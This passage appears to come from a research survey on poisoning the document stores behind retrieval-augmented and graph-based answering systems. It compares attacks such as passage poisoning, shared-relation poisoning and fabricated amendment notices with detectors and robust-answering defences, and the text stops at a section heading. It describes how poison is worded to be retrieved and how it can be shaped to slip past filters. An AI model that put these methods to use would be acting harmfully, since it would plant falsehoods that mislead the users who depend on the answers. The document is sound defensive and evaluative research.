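Yingyan He indexed two volumes of official guidance on the UK building regulations in LightRAG, which produced 850 passages, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The 150 test questions cover requirements such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Each depends on a particular provision, so they are not multi-hop in the sense of the Kestrel example, but a program can check the answers against exact values. He registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before the first attack, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The evidence is still one master's thesis on one system, and the same person wrote the questions, ran the attacks and analysed the results.

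The scoring rule is strict. For each response,

$$s=\mathbf{1}[\text{no correct value}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{attacker's value present}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no refusal}]$$

so a response that contains both the true and the false stair width does not count. The system answered every question three times, and an attack on a question succeeded only if *s* was 1 in at least two of the three runs.

With five passages per question, passage poisoning succeeded on 33 of the 150 targets (22%). The next table shows the effect of the budget. The table's rates are averages over all individual runs, so the last row gives 24.2% instead of 22%.

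| Passages per question | Attacker's value replaced the correct one | Correct value missing | Poison's share of cited references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 37.1% | 23% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 47.8% | 32% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 61.1% | 42% |

The extra passages increased the poison's share of the evidence, which suggests that the model gives weight to repetition. Better retrieval does not explain their effect, because the answers cited the poison in every run even when there was only one passage. The extra passages did not push out the genuine evidence either, since the average answer cited about 3.5 genuine references with one poison passage and about 7 with five.

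The result for the same question could also change from run to run. With five passages, the attacker's value appeared in none of the three runs for 93 targets, in one run for 24, in two for 14 and in all three for 19. The ASR would be 12.7% if success were required in all three runs and 38% if one run were enough. Most of the other studies in the table give a single figure per test, so a reader cannot tell how much it would change if the test were repeated.

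Shared-relation poisoning, which follows the idea behind GragPoison, succeeded on 22 targets. It did worse than passage poisoning, although He had predicted it would do better. On 20 targets only passage poisoning worked, and on 9 only shared-relation poisoning did. This is good evidence against the prediction but weaker evidence that passage poisoning is the stronger attack, because the difference did not reach the threshold He had set to allow for testing seven hypotheses.

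In 127 paired tests of passage poisoning, false values that loosened a safety requirement and false values that tightened it each succeeded 18.1% of the time. Accuracy on questions that the attacker had not targeted fell by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.7, so it is unclear whether the poison affected those questions.

#### Fabricated amendments

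He also planted three false notices, each announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed a requirement. One claimed that the minimum width of certain escape stairs had risen from 800 mm to 900 mm. The system answered each of the three questions three times on each of two indexes, and all 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the original.

The strict ASR was zero. The answers still mentioned the true value as the earlier requirement, and the scoring program marked 10 of the 18 as correct and the other 8 as partly correct. Under the substring rule that Zou and colleagues used for PoisonedRAG, all 18 would have counted as successes. Three cases are too few for a general rate, but they show that the strict rule can miss the kind of poison that CorruptRAG, GragPoison and KEPo rely on, which includes the old fact but describes it as out of date.

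#### Removing the graph

A later test by He repeated the passage attack on 75 of the targets, with LightRAG switched to a mode that uses only vector search. Before the attack, the system answered 65 correctly and refused 4. Afterwards it answered 53 correctly, so passage poisoning doesn't need the graph to work.

The graph may have made the damage worse. With the graph on, the same poison removed the correct value from 60% of answers to the same 75 questions, so at most 40% could have been correct, compared with 71% with the graph off. He cautions against using the vector-only test to measure the graph's effect, because it ran each question once instead of three times. LightRAG gives the model descriptions of entities and relations as well as passages, so a false claim can reach the prompt by two routes. By contrast, Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG was less effective against both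 of their graph systems.

#### Confidence in wrong answers

Poisoning made the system less accurate, but its answers sounded almost as sure. Accuracy among answered questions fell from 89.6% to 68.0% on a poisoned index, while the share of answers that stated a requirement firmly, with words such as "must" and no hedging, fell only from 62.8% to 58.6%. Firm wording was more common in wrong answers than in correct ones (75% against 56%), but that comparison includes only 16 wrong answers, which is surprisingly few given that the main undefended run of the graph attack had 34 strict successes.

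A better test asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. He converted a rating *r* into a probability of (*r* − 1)/4 and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{r}\frac{n_r}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_r-\frac{r-1}{4}\,\right|$$

where *n*ᵣ is the number of answers with rating *r* and *n* is the total. A value of 0 would mean that stated confidence matched accuracy at every level. The error was 0.104 on the clean index and 0.309 on the index with passage poison. The model gave the top rating to 134 answers to targeted questions, and only 11.9% of them were correct. A user who relied on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would have missed most of the damage.

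### Why the thesis's rates are so far below GragPoison's

GragPoison succeeded on 89.3% of MuSiQue questions when Liang and colleagues ran it on LightRAG, about six times the rate for shared-relation poisoning in the thesis. Scoring explains part of the difference. GragPoison's rate is untargeted, and the closest equivalent in the thesis is the share of answers that lacked the correct value. That share was about 51% for shared-relation poisoning, which leaves a gap of 38 points.

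The same adjustment nearly closes the gap for passage poisoning. Liang and colleagues report an untargeted ASR of 59.6% for PoisonedRAG on LightRAG, and in the thesis the correct value was missing from 61.1% of answers. The match may be partly luck, because the error rates before the attack probably differed. But it suggests that He's system was not unusually hard to poison and that the graph attack was weaker than the original.

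The graph attack's design supports that explanation. Its texts stated that a requirement applied to a different range of cases. He did not present them as newer information because he wanted to compare the graph with the passages, but a later date was the most effective part of GragPoison's wording in the original tests. He also used five texts per target, while GragPoison by default uses eight for each false relation.

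The graph was also denser, with about 1.9 relations per entity, more than four times the ratio in Liang and colleagues' MuSiQue graph. A false entity with a few relations would therefore have stood out less. The prompt could hold up to 30,000 tokens and 20 passages, which left plenty of room for genuine evidence.

The choice of answering model probably doesn't explain the difference between the thesis's results and those of Liang and colleagues. A more resistant model should have weakened passage poisoning too, but the adjusted rates for that attack hardly differ. The models do differ in resistance. When Zhurekbay and colleagues compared eight models, GPT-4o-mini, which Liang and colleagues used, was the easiest to mislead, with an average ASR of 82% over five attacks. DeepSeek-V4-flash, the predecessor of the model in the thesis, was the hardest, at 46%. The thesis shows that a high ASR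 isn't inevitable on LightRAG, but it is weak evidence of how the full GragPoison attack would perform on the same documents.

### What the answering model contributes

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' comparison, CorruptRAG-AK's success rate varied by 42 percentage points across the eight models, while the average rates of the five attacks differed by only 21. A success rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how the attack will perform on another.

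A stronger model is not reliably safer, as the comparisons of GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o on false passages and of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on false triples showed. A model that follows its documents closely answers better when they are right and worse when they are wrong, which can help an attacker.

The model's prior knowledge gives limited protection. When Liang and colleagues removed the instructions that discourage Microsoft GraphRAG's model from using what it learned in training, GragPoison's ASR fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points, with the largest drop on medical questions. They did not tell the model to check the retrieved facts against its own knowledge, which might lower the ASR further. Such an instruction could not help with facts the model has never encountered, such as the home town of a small pump maker.

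The model sometimes points out conflicting evidence. In the thesis, 9.4% of correct answers on a poisoned index mentioned a conflict between sources, compared with none on the clean index. But a conflict alone does not make the model answer correctly. With the fabricated amendments, the system also gave both values in its answer, but it told the reader to follow the false one.

Retrieving more text can help either the attacker or the defender. Pereira and colleagues split a false claim among five documents, each of which looks mostly harmless, and tested the attack in 108 configurations that included graph-based retrieval on HotpotQA. Retrieving more documents made it more likely that several parts of the claim would reach the model together, while adding clean databases reduced the influence of the poisoned documents. A longer prompt therefore protects a multi-hop question only if the added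 text is genuine evidence.

### Deliberate poison and ordinary errors

Document collections also contain false statements that nobody planted, such as typing mistakes and outdated figures. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how such errors affect five models. They turned multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles, then had a language model write 12 damaged versions of each article, one for each combination of four error types and three levels of severity. For each of 700 questions, a filter limited the system's search to either the clean articles or those with one type and severity of error.

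The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without documents and 98.6% with clean ones. With articles that stated a plausible wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 27%. This is lower than its accuracy without documents, so the false articles led the model to give wrong answers to some questions that it could have answered alone.

Articles that asserted something false did much more harm than articles with irrelevant filler or small numerical mistakes that left the correct answer intact. Depending on the model, false assertions overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that had been correct with clean articles. A model's accuracy without documents did not predict how well it would resist false assertions.

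An honest mistake can therefore mislead a model as badly as deliberate poison if it fills the context. Attackers have an advantage mainly because they can make their text fill it. Yang and colleagues' filter kept all clean articles from the model in the error conditions, and five PoisonedRAG passages similarly took all five places in Zou and colleagues' HotpotQA test. But in an ordinary document store, an outdated address for Orrin Works would compete with newer invoices and contracts, and nobody would have worded it to match the Kestrel question or added supporting relations to raise its rank.

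The comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues do not intend the benchmark for multi-hop questions, and its multiple-choice format shows the model the correct answer among the options. The articles also come directly from the test questions, which explains the near-perfect score with clean documents. Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the damaged versions, so their style may affect the results.

### Older and newer models

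Many of the highest rates come from models that their developers have since replaced. Zou and colleagues measured their 99% rate on PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. The headline results for AuthChain, GragPoison and LogicPoison come from GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024.

Researchers have tested newer models mainly with false passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer 91% of the time under CorruptRAG-AK. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that recent models from three companies accepted a false chain in a software graph. These results show that newer models have not solved the problem.

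There is less evidence for graphs built from text. The thesis used a 2026 model, but it also changed the attack, so its low rate cannot show that newer models resist GragPoison. LogicPoison's headline result has the same limitation. None of the studies in the table covers the most capable models available in October 2026.

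## Detecting poison from text, embeddings and model internals

A defender who cannot check where Orrin Works is based can still look for signs that someone wrote a passage to mislead the system. The wording may be unnatural, several retrieved passages may be too similar to each other, or one passage may have an unusual effect inside the answering model. A detector turns such a sign into a score and flags whatever crosses a threshold. Its value depends on its detection rate (the share of poison it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of clean material it flags).

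### Perplexity and the base rate

Defenders look for unnatural writing using perplexity, the measure of surprise that *KEPo* also uses in its argument for invented histories. Strings of words chosen by following a retriever's gradients tend to have high perplexity, but false prose may not if it is fluent.

Liang and colleagues compared GragPoison's passages with clean text from the same datasets and reported the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poison passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.53 when GPT-4o wrote the poison and 0.68 when Llama wrote it. For the Llama text, a threshold that caught 80% of the poison also flagged 60% of the clean text.

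It is unclear which language model produced the scores in this test. Liang and colleagues name cl100k_base, but that is OpenAI's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and does not assign them the probabilities the scores require. A different model might separate the two kinds of text better or worse.

Even the better result is useless for searching a whole collection, because poison is so rare. Let π be the share of passages that are poison, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

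$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a collection of a million passages contains 500 poison passages, the number that Zou and colleagues used to attack 100 questions. With a true positive rate *t* of 80% and a false positive rate *f* of 60%, the detector flags 400 poison passages and about 600,000 clean ones, so about one alarm in 1,500 is real. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged passage would need about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.04%.

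### Filtering what the search returns

The odds improve if the detector examines only the passages retrieved for a question, because an attacked question may have five poison passages among ten or fifteen candidates.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAGuard, which fetches 15 passages instead of 5 and splits each one in two. It calculates the log-perplexity of each half and removes a passage if the two values differ too much, if either is too high, or if the whole passage is too similar to the question. The limits come from 1,000 passages drawn at random from the database, with the most extreme 2.5% counting as suspicious. This approach suits the PoisonedRAG attack, whose passages join a string meant to get them retrieved to a false claim.

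Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. TrustRAG groups them by vector similarity and word overlap, then looks for a malicious group. Poison passages written for the same question tend to be close together, and *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. In 896 of 900 cases, the average distance between poison passages was smaller than their distance from clean ones.

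GuardRAG retrieves ten passages, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distance between their vectors. It sets the distance limit separately for each question, at the largest gap in the sorted list of distances from each passage to its nearest neighbour. For each group *C* of at least three passages, it then calculates

$$S(C)=\frac{\cos(\mathbf{q},\boldsymbol{\mu}_C)\,\log(|C|+1)}{\sigma_C+\epsilon}$$

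where **μ** is the centre of the group, σ the average distance of its members from that centre, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight group close to the question gets the highest score, and GuardRAG deletes it.

The table shows results on HotpotQA with the white-box form of PoisonedRAG and five poison passages per question. Cheng and colleagues ran the tests in the first four rows, including the test of TrustRAG, a competitor to their own method. Jiao and colleagues ran the test in the last row.

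| Filter | Poison removed | Clean passages removed, attack | Clean passages removed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 41.3% | 70.4% | 21.7% |
| Perplexity in shorter windows | 72.6% | 19.3% | 8.5% |
| RAGuard | 94.1% | 9.9% | 6.3% |
| TrustRAG | 98.4% | 68.6% | 33.1% |
| GuardRAG | 99.0% | 1.0% | 11.4% |

None of these filters needs access to the answering model, which makes them easy to add to an existing system.

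However, RAGuard's figures are inconsistent. It removes a passage that fails any one of its three tests, so adding a test cannot reduce the number of clean passages it removes. Yet Cheng and colleagues report a false positive rate on HotpotQA of 43.1% with two of the tests and 9.9% with all three. Unless the experiments used different passages, one of those figures must be wrong. The similarity test is also puzzling as described. Most of the 1,000 random passages have nothing to do with the question, so almost any passage the search returns, true or false, should be more similar to the question than 97.5% of them.

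False positives do more harm on multi-hop questions because losing one passage can break the chain. If a filter removes each clean passage independently with probability *f*, all *h* passages a question needs will survive with probability (1 − *f*)ʰ. For the three Kestrel documents, that is 73% at a false positive rate of 9.9% and 18% at 43.1%. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report 98.8% correct answers on HotpotQA after filtering. Either the lost passages rarely mattered or GPT-3.5 could answer many of the questions without them.

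They also give a formal guarantee of accuracy, but it assumes that a retrieved passage is no more likely to be poison than one picked at random from the database. Attackers write their passages so that the search returns them far more often than a random pick would.

### When genuine sources agree

GuardRAG suits multi-hop questions in one respect, because the genuine evidence is often about different things. A product sheet, a supplier directory and a local guide are unlikely to form a tight group, but five poisoned passages that all connect the Kestrel pump to the River Lune probably would form one. With Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA, GuardRAG cut the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG from 77% to 6%.

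Whenever GuardRAG finds groups of three or more passages, it deletes the highest-scoring one, even if there has been no attack. Without poison, that group is genuine, which is why GuardRAG removed more clean passages without an attack than during one. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

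This could help an attacker who plants a single passage. Suppose that several contracts and delivery notes place Orrin Works in Dunmere in much the same words, and one false passage places it in Calder Bay. GuardRAG could delete the contracts and delivery notes and leave the false passage. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when the search returns only a few poison passages. AuthChain, CorruptRAG and DenialRAG can all work with a single poison passage, which GuardRAG can remove only if it groups that passage with genuine ones.

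Attackers who know about a filter may also write passages that evade it. Jiao and colleagues gave one attacker feedback from GuardRAG while it chose its passages. The filter then removed only 72% of the poison, and the ASR was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. In a milder test, they designed the five poisoned passages to fall into two groups, and the ASR stayed at 6%. But the passages must nearly always have stayed in one group, because GuardRAG deletes only one group and it removed 99% of the poison. If they had split into groups of three and two, it could have removed at most 60%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well GuardRAG handles poison that is spread out.

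The corresponding tests of RAGuard are even weaker. In one test, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false passages, and in the other they had people rewrite them. On HotpotQA, RAGuard caught 93.8% of the passages in the first test and 97.7% in the second, but neither attacker adjusted the text based on RAGuard's scores.

### Attention inside the answering model

A single false passage that overrides nine genuine ones must influence the answer more than they do. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, look for that influence in the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. They average the weights over all layers and heads. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the resulting weight from answer token *i* to input token *j*, the percentage of attention that passage *p* receives is

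$$a_p=100\times\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in p}A_{ij}}{\sum_{p'}\sum_i\sum_{j\in p'}A_{ij}}$$

Some versions count only the 5 or 10 most-attended tokens in each passage, so long passages gain no advantage. If the variance of these percentages is above a threshold, the Attention-Variance Filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and measures again. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the defender assumes could be poison. In the main tests, that limit was one passage in ten.

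For the version that counts all tokens, Choudhary and colleagues used clean retrievals to set the variance threshold at 26.2. If one of *n* passages exceeds the average percentage of attention by *d* and the others share the rest equally, the variance is *d*²/(*n* − 1). With ten passages, the variance reaches 26.2 when *d* is about 15, so the filter acts once a single passage receives about a quarter of the attention.

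In a multi-hop question, that passage may well be genuine. Only the local guide names the River Ash, so a model that answers correctly can be expected to concentrate on it. Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two clean passages support the correct answer, and they warn that the filter may otherwise remove the evidence it is meant to protect. The Kestrel documents violate that assumption at every hop. On HotpotQA, the filter had a lower ASR than a defence that votes over isolated passages in all six settings, but this is an easy comparison because a model that sees one passage at a time usually cannot answer a multi-hop question.

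The filter works well where its assumptions hold. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, it reduced the ASR of planted instructions on Llama 2 from 88.2% to between 1.6% and 5.0%, depending on the version. Across the tests, accuracy without an attack fell by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. The defender needs attention weights, but they can come from a different model. For GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B as a stand-in, and PoisonedRAG's ASR on RealtimeQA fell from 26.6% to between 9.2% and 11.0%.

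They also report an average identification rate of 0.78 on a test in which the detector was given a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question and had to pick the poisoned one. Guessing would score 0.5. A real defender sees only one set and does not know whether it is poisoned, so the 0.78 is not a detection rate.

When Choudhary and colleagues optimised poison passages against the filter, the ASR averaged 22% and reached 35% in the worst case. These attacks needed full access to the model and the other retrieved passages, and up to about three hours of computing per question. Each test covered only 20 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

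### Activations and poisoned answers

Attention weights are a small part of a model's internal state. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. It records them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and trains a neural network on them to tell poisoned answers from correct ones.

The network learns from groups of three examples. The examples *a* and *b* have the same label and *c* has the other, and the network maps them to points that minimise

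$$L=\max\big(\operatorname{dist}(a,b)-\operatorname{dist}(a,c)+m,\;0\big)$$

The loss is zero when *c* is at least the margin *m* farther from *a* than *b* is. After training, a new answer gets the label of the nearest of 100 stored examples.

On HotpotQA, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 98.5% of poisoned answers across five models. Its false positive rate averaged 3.7% and ranged from 1.6% to 7.0%, so the abstract's "close to 1%" is too optimistic for this multi-hop dataset. With only one false passage among the five retrieved, it still detected 97.0% to 98.9% of poisoned answers on the three models tested. Spelling and grammatical errors in clean passages made little difference.

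It is less clear what the network has learned to recognise. The training data contain correct answers based on accurate passages and false answers based on poison, but no ordinary mistakes. If the supplier directory were out of date, the model's wrong answer would fit neither group. Access to the activations may also add little. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model in both cases, RevPRAG detected 97.3% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1.7%, while a RoBERTa text classifier detected 95.6% with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The classifier reads the retrieved passages and needs no access to the answering model.

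RevPRAG flags an answer without identifying the passage responsible, so an operator can withhold the answer but still has to find the poisoned passage. The tests cover three existing ways of writing poisoned passages, none of which is designed to evade the detector. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to attacks designed to do so.

### Tracing an answer to the words that drive it

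Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to recover the attacker's answer as well as detect the attack. Their method, TRACE, measures how much each token in a passage would affect the model's tendency to begin an answer with a set phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". If **x**ᵢ is the vector of token *i* and *y* the set phrase, the influence of the token is

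$$I(\mathbf{x}_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}\log P(y\mid\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n)\big\rVert_2$$

TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each of the five retrieved passages, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. In its balanced setting, it flags a phrase as suspicious if it recurs in at least four passages. TRACE then repeats the calculation with the suspicious phrase in place of *y* and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur in at least three passages. Against PoisonedRAG, the words "River Lune" should recur. TRACE needs gradients, so the defender must have access to the model's weights.

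The balanced setting detected 88.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 13.2%, averaged over three models and three datasets. The paper also reports detection above 90% and false positives below 10%, but in different settings. Genuine agreement between passages also causes false positives here. The rate was 39.2% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer.

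On HotpotQA, the setting that favours detection caught 95% to 98% of attacks on the three models in one comparison. Across the models tested, however, the attacker's answer was among the suspect words for only 70% to 82% of questions. Bridge entities may partly explain the lower range. The Kestrel question does not contain the name Orrin Works, so TRACE would not exclude that name, and many passages about the pump would mention it. Bridge entities could also cause false alarms on clean multi-hop questions.

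RAGForensics uses a language model to trace a wrong answer back to the texts that support it. When Chen and colleagues ran it on HotpotQA, it detected 85% to 93% of attacks, slightly fewer than TRACE, and took longer. It helps only after a user doubts the answer, and poisoned systems often sound as confident as clean ones.

Poisoned questions, like poisoned passages, are rare, so the base rate matters again. Suppose an attacker targets 100 of the 100,000 questions that employees ask in a year. At its balanced rates, TRACE would raise 88 real alarms and about 13,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 150 would be real. At its HotpotQA rates for Llama 3 8B, RevPRAG would raise 97 real alarms and about 1,700 false ones, so about one in 18 would be real. Chen and colleagues make the same point about TRACE and recommend it as a first screen before a more careful check, not as an automatic block.

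TRACE also states that it is not a general detector. It looks for an answer that several passages repeat, so single-passage attacks are outside its scope.

### Descriptions in a graph

All the filters above examine passages or answers based on passages. Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG also pass model-written descriptions of entities and relations to the answering model. Liang and colleagues tested perplexity on GragPoison's source text, not on these descriptions. Perplexity would probably work even worse on the descriptions, because the same model writes the true and false ones in the same style.

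Merging could also hide the groups that GuardRAG looks for. If five false passages place Orrin Works in Calder Bay, the graph may contain only one node for Calder Bay and one relation to Orrin Works, which are too few items for a group of three. GragPoison's supporting entities would add more items, but so would the genuine neighbours of a real town, and their descriptions may be just as similar.

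The attention threshold would also need recalibration. Thornton's pipeline puts about 110 items in the prompt, and by the variance formula above, one of them would need about 54% of all the attention to pass a threshold of 26.2, compared with 25% for one of ten. A false relation could decide the answer with much less attention than that and stay below the threshold.

Liang and colleagues tested one detector on Microsoft GraphRAG. They generated three answers from the same context with some randomness and had a language model compare the reasoning, expecting conflicting evidence to make it unstable. The check stopped about 10% of GragPoison's attacks on the geographic and medical questions and was ineffective on the cyber-security ones. It probably did poorly because GragPoison's invented update resolves the conflict, so the model can reach the same wrong answer by the same reasoning every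 time.

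## Checking the evidence hop by hop

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that limits the influence of poisoned passages on the answer without having to detect or remove them. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. If one of ten passages is false, it can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

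The answers are free text, so the system cannot just count votes. In the keyword version, software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then answers the question from those keywords alone. The decoding version combines the passages while the model is writing. At each step, the model uses each passage separately to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across passages. No probability exceeds 1, so one false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

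### What RobustRAG guarantees

The guarantee is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose that the system retrieves *k* passages, of which the attacker controls up to *k*′. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the two most popular answers among the *k* − *k*′ genuine passages, the winner cannot change as long as

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

Each false passage can add only one vote to the runner-up, so with one false passage in ten, the leading answer needs a margin of at least two votes among the other nine. This holds whatever the false passage contains, even if the attacker knows the documents, the model and the defence.

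For written answers, Xiang and colleagues work out every response the attacker could cause and take the worst score. Certified accuracy is the share of questions on which even the worst response contains the correct answer. With one false passage in ten and two 7-billion-parameter models, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice news questions, 31% to 38% on news questions with short written answers, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. It fell to zero when half the passages were false.

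These certificates can be calculated only for test questions, because the calculation requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. An operator whose system has a certified accuracy of 38% still cannot know which answers to new questions are safe. RobustRAG makes ten calls, but it took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG because each call reads a single passage.

### Why the Kestrel question breaks it

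The guarantee holds only if several passages can each answer the question on their own. No passage can do this for the Kestrel question, because the product sheet, the supplier directory and the local guide each contain only one link of the chain. RobustRAG instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when a passage does not help, so the model should give that reply for all three genuine documents.

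Now add one poison passage of the kind AuthChain writes, with a complete false chain from the pump to the River Lune. It is the only passage that produces an answer. The keyword version keeps a word if its count reaches

$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\;\beta)$$

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set *α* to 0.2 and *β* to 3. The threshold falls with *n* so that the system does not discard every keyword when few passages help. Here *n* is 1 and the threshold is 0.2, so a single mention is enough. "River Lune" survives with no competition, and the model answers from it.

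RobustRAG can also group neighbouring passages and answer from each group, but this rarely puts all the documents in a chain into the same group. If the three Kestrel documents are among ten passages in random order, and the system splits the passages into three groups of three with one left over, the chance that all three documents share a group is 1 in 40. Even then, the River Ash would get one vote, the same as the River Lune.

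Choudhary and colleagues report that this problem makes RobustRAG ineffective on HotpotQA because the separate answers are always "I don't know", but their results show only a partial failure. Without an attack, the keyword version answered 43% to 59% of HotpotQA questions correctly, roughly matching or exceeding ordinary RAG. With one poison passage in ten, the ASR was 16% to 25%, compared with 58% to 90% for ordinary RAG. If every genuine passage had produced "I don't know", the attack should have succeeded almost every time the poison passage answered the question.

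So either some HotpotQA questions can be answered from one passage, or the model supplied the answer from its training. RobustRAG allows the second possibility because, when no passage produces any keywords, it discards the passages and asks the model the question alone. That fallback is useless for a private fact such as where a small pump maker is based. Multi-hop questions still weakened the defence, since attacks on the keyword version had an ASR of only 5% to 10% on Natural Questions, with the same Wikipedia passages as a source.

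Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on single-hop questions. For a multi-hop question, they suggest splitting it into sub-questions and applying RobustRAG to each. The guarantee would cover the final answer only if it held at every hop. If it held for 38% of sub-questions, independently at each hop, it would cover about 14% of two-hop chains and 5% of three-hop chains. Each link would also need duplicate evidence. If the supplier directory is the only document that gives Orrin Works's address, Dunmere has one vote, which is too few to guarantee anything against one false passage.

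A graph makes the guarantee even harder to apply. Liang and colleagues argue that separating passages does not work in Microsoft GraphRAG, because its context mixes entities, relations, summaries and text. One false document can appear there as a passage, an entity description and several relations, so an operator who assumes there is only one false document cannot assume that the prompt contains only one false item.

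### Checks that leave the false relation in place

The simplest checks at answer time change the question or the instructions without changing the evidence. Liang and colleagues tested two against GragPoison on Microsoft GraphRAG. In the first, they had GPT-4o reword each question five times and averaged the results. In the second, they let the model use knowledge from its training. The attacker in these tests knew the relations behind each question.

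| Question set | ASR with no defence | Change with reworded questions | Change with the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 91.1% | −1.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Geographic | 81.1% | 0.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Medical | 83.5% | −2.9 points | −5.8 points |
| Cyber-security | 98.2% | 0.0 points | −0.9 points |

Rewording the question fails because the poison is already in the graph. If an employee asked "What river is in the home town of the company behind the Kestrel pump?", the system would still match the question to the Kestrel pump and Orrin Works, then collect the relations attached to them, including Orrin Works' edges to both Dunmere and Calder Bay. GragPoison's false relation copies the wording of the true one, so a new phrasing could separate them only by containing "Dunmere", which is part of what the employee is trying to find out.

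Liang and colleagues give two reasons why the model's own knowledge helped so little: it may cover a specialised subject less fully than the document store does, and the system favours retrieved evidence even when that knowledge includes the fact.

The third check, which compared the reasoning behind three answers, stopped about 10% of attacks at best. All three answers came from the same poisoned context, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The check also triples the number of answers the system has to generate.

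### HoG-GRAG looks for conflicts at each hop

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents Hop-wise Guard for GraphRAG (HoG-GRAG), a defence that checks the retrieved evidence before it reaches the model that writes the final answer. HoG-GRAG splits the question into ordered sub-questions and answers each one from the retrieved part of the graph, using each answer to fill a gap in the next sub-question.

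At each hop, a model must list every answer the context supports, with the evidence for each. It may not use outside knowledge, prefer one answer to another or leave out an answer because another sentence denies it. This last rule removes much of GragPoison's advantage. The attack relies on a claim that Orrin Works has moved and that the old address is no longer valid, but the model has to list the old address anyway.

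If *C*ᵢ is the set of answers at hop *i*, HoG-GRAG raises an alarm when

$$|C_i|=0\qquad\text{or}\qquad|C_i|>1$$

An empty set means a link is missing, and more than one answer means the evidence conflicts. For the Kestrel question, the check would run as follows.

| Hop | Sub-question | Answers in the retrieved graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which company makes the Kestrel pump? | Orrin Works | Continue |
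| 2 | In which town is Orrin Works based? | Dunmere, Calder Bay | Alarm |
| 3 | Which river runs through that town? | Not yet asked | |

Because the alarm identifies the hop, the repair can be local. HoG-GRAG prunes the entities and relations it flags as compromised and keeps the rest. If a hop has no answer, it searches the full graph for the missing link and adds only the evidence the hop needs. If a later hop cannot be completed, it can backtrack to an earlier one.

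Backtracking helps when the false branch is a dead end. If the graph contains no river for Calder Bay, the third hop fails there, and the repair can return to Dunmere. But in a targeted attack, the attacker also connects Calder Bay to the River Lune. Both branches then lead to a river, so completing the chain does not show which town is correct.

At the last hop, no later step can expose a dead end. HoG-GRAG scores each candidate *c* by how much of its evidence also supported the earlier hops:

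$$\operatorname{score}(c)=\Big|\Phi(c)\cap\bigcup_{t=1}^{H-1}E_t\Big|$$

Here Φ(*c*) is the evidence for the candidate, *E*ₜ is the evidence accepted at hop *t*, and *H* is the number of hops. The rule favours an answer that fits the rest of the chain, but true evidence for a multi-hop question is often scattered. The local guide supports the River Ash but nothing earlier in the Kestrel chain, so the River Ash could score zero. If the system counts a whole passage as one piece of evidence, a poison passage that correctly names the pump's maker and then gives the wrong river could score higher. The rule might therefore favour the complete chains that AuthChain writes.

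### How many answers HoG-GRAG recovers

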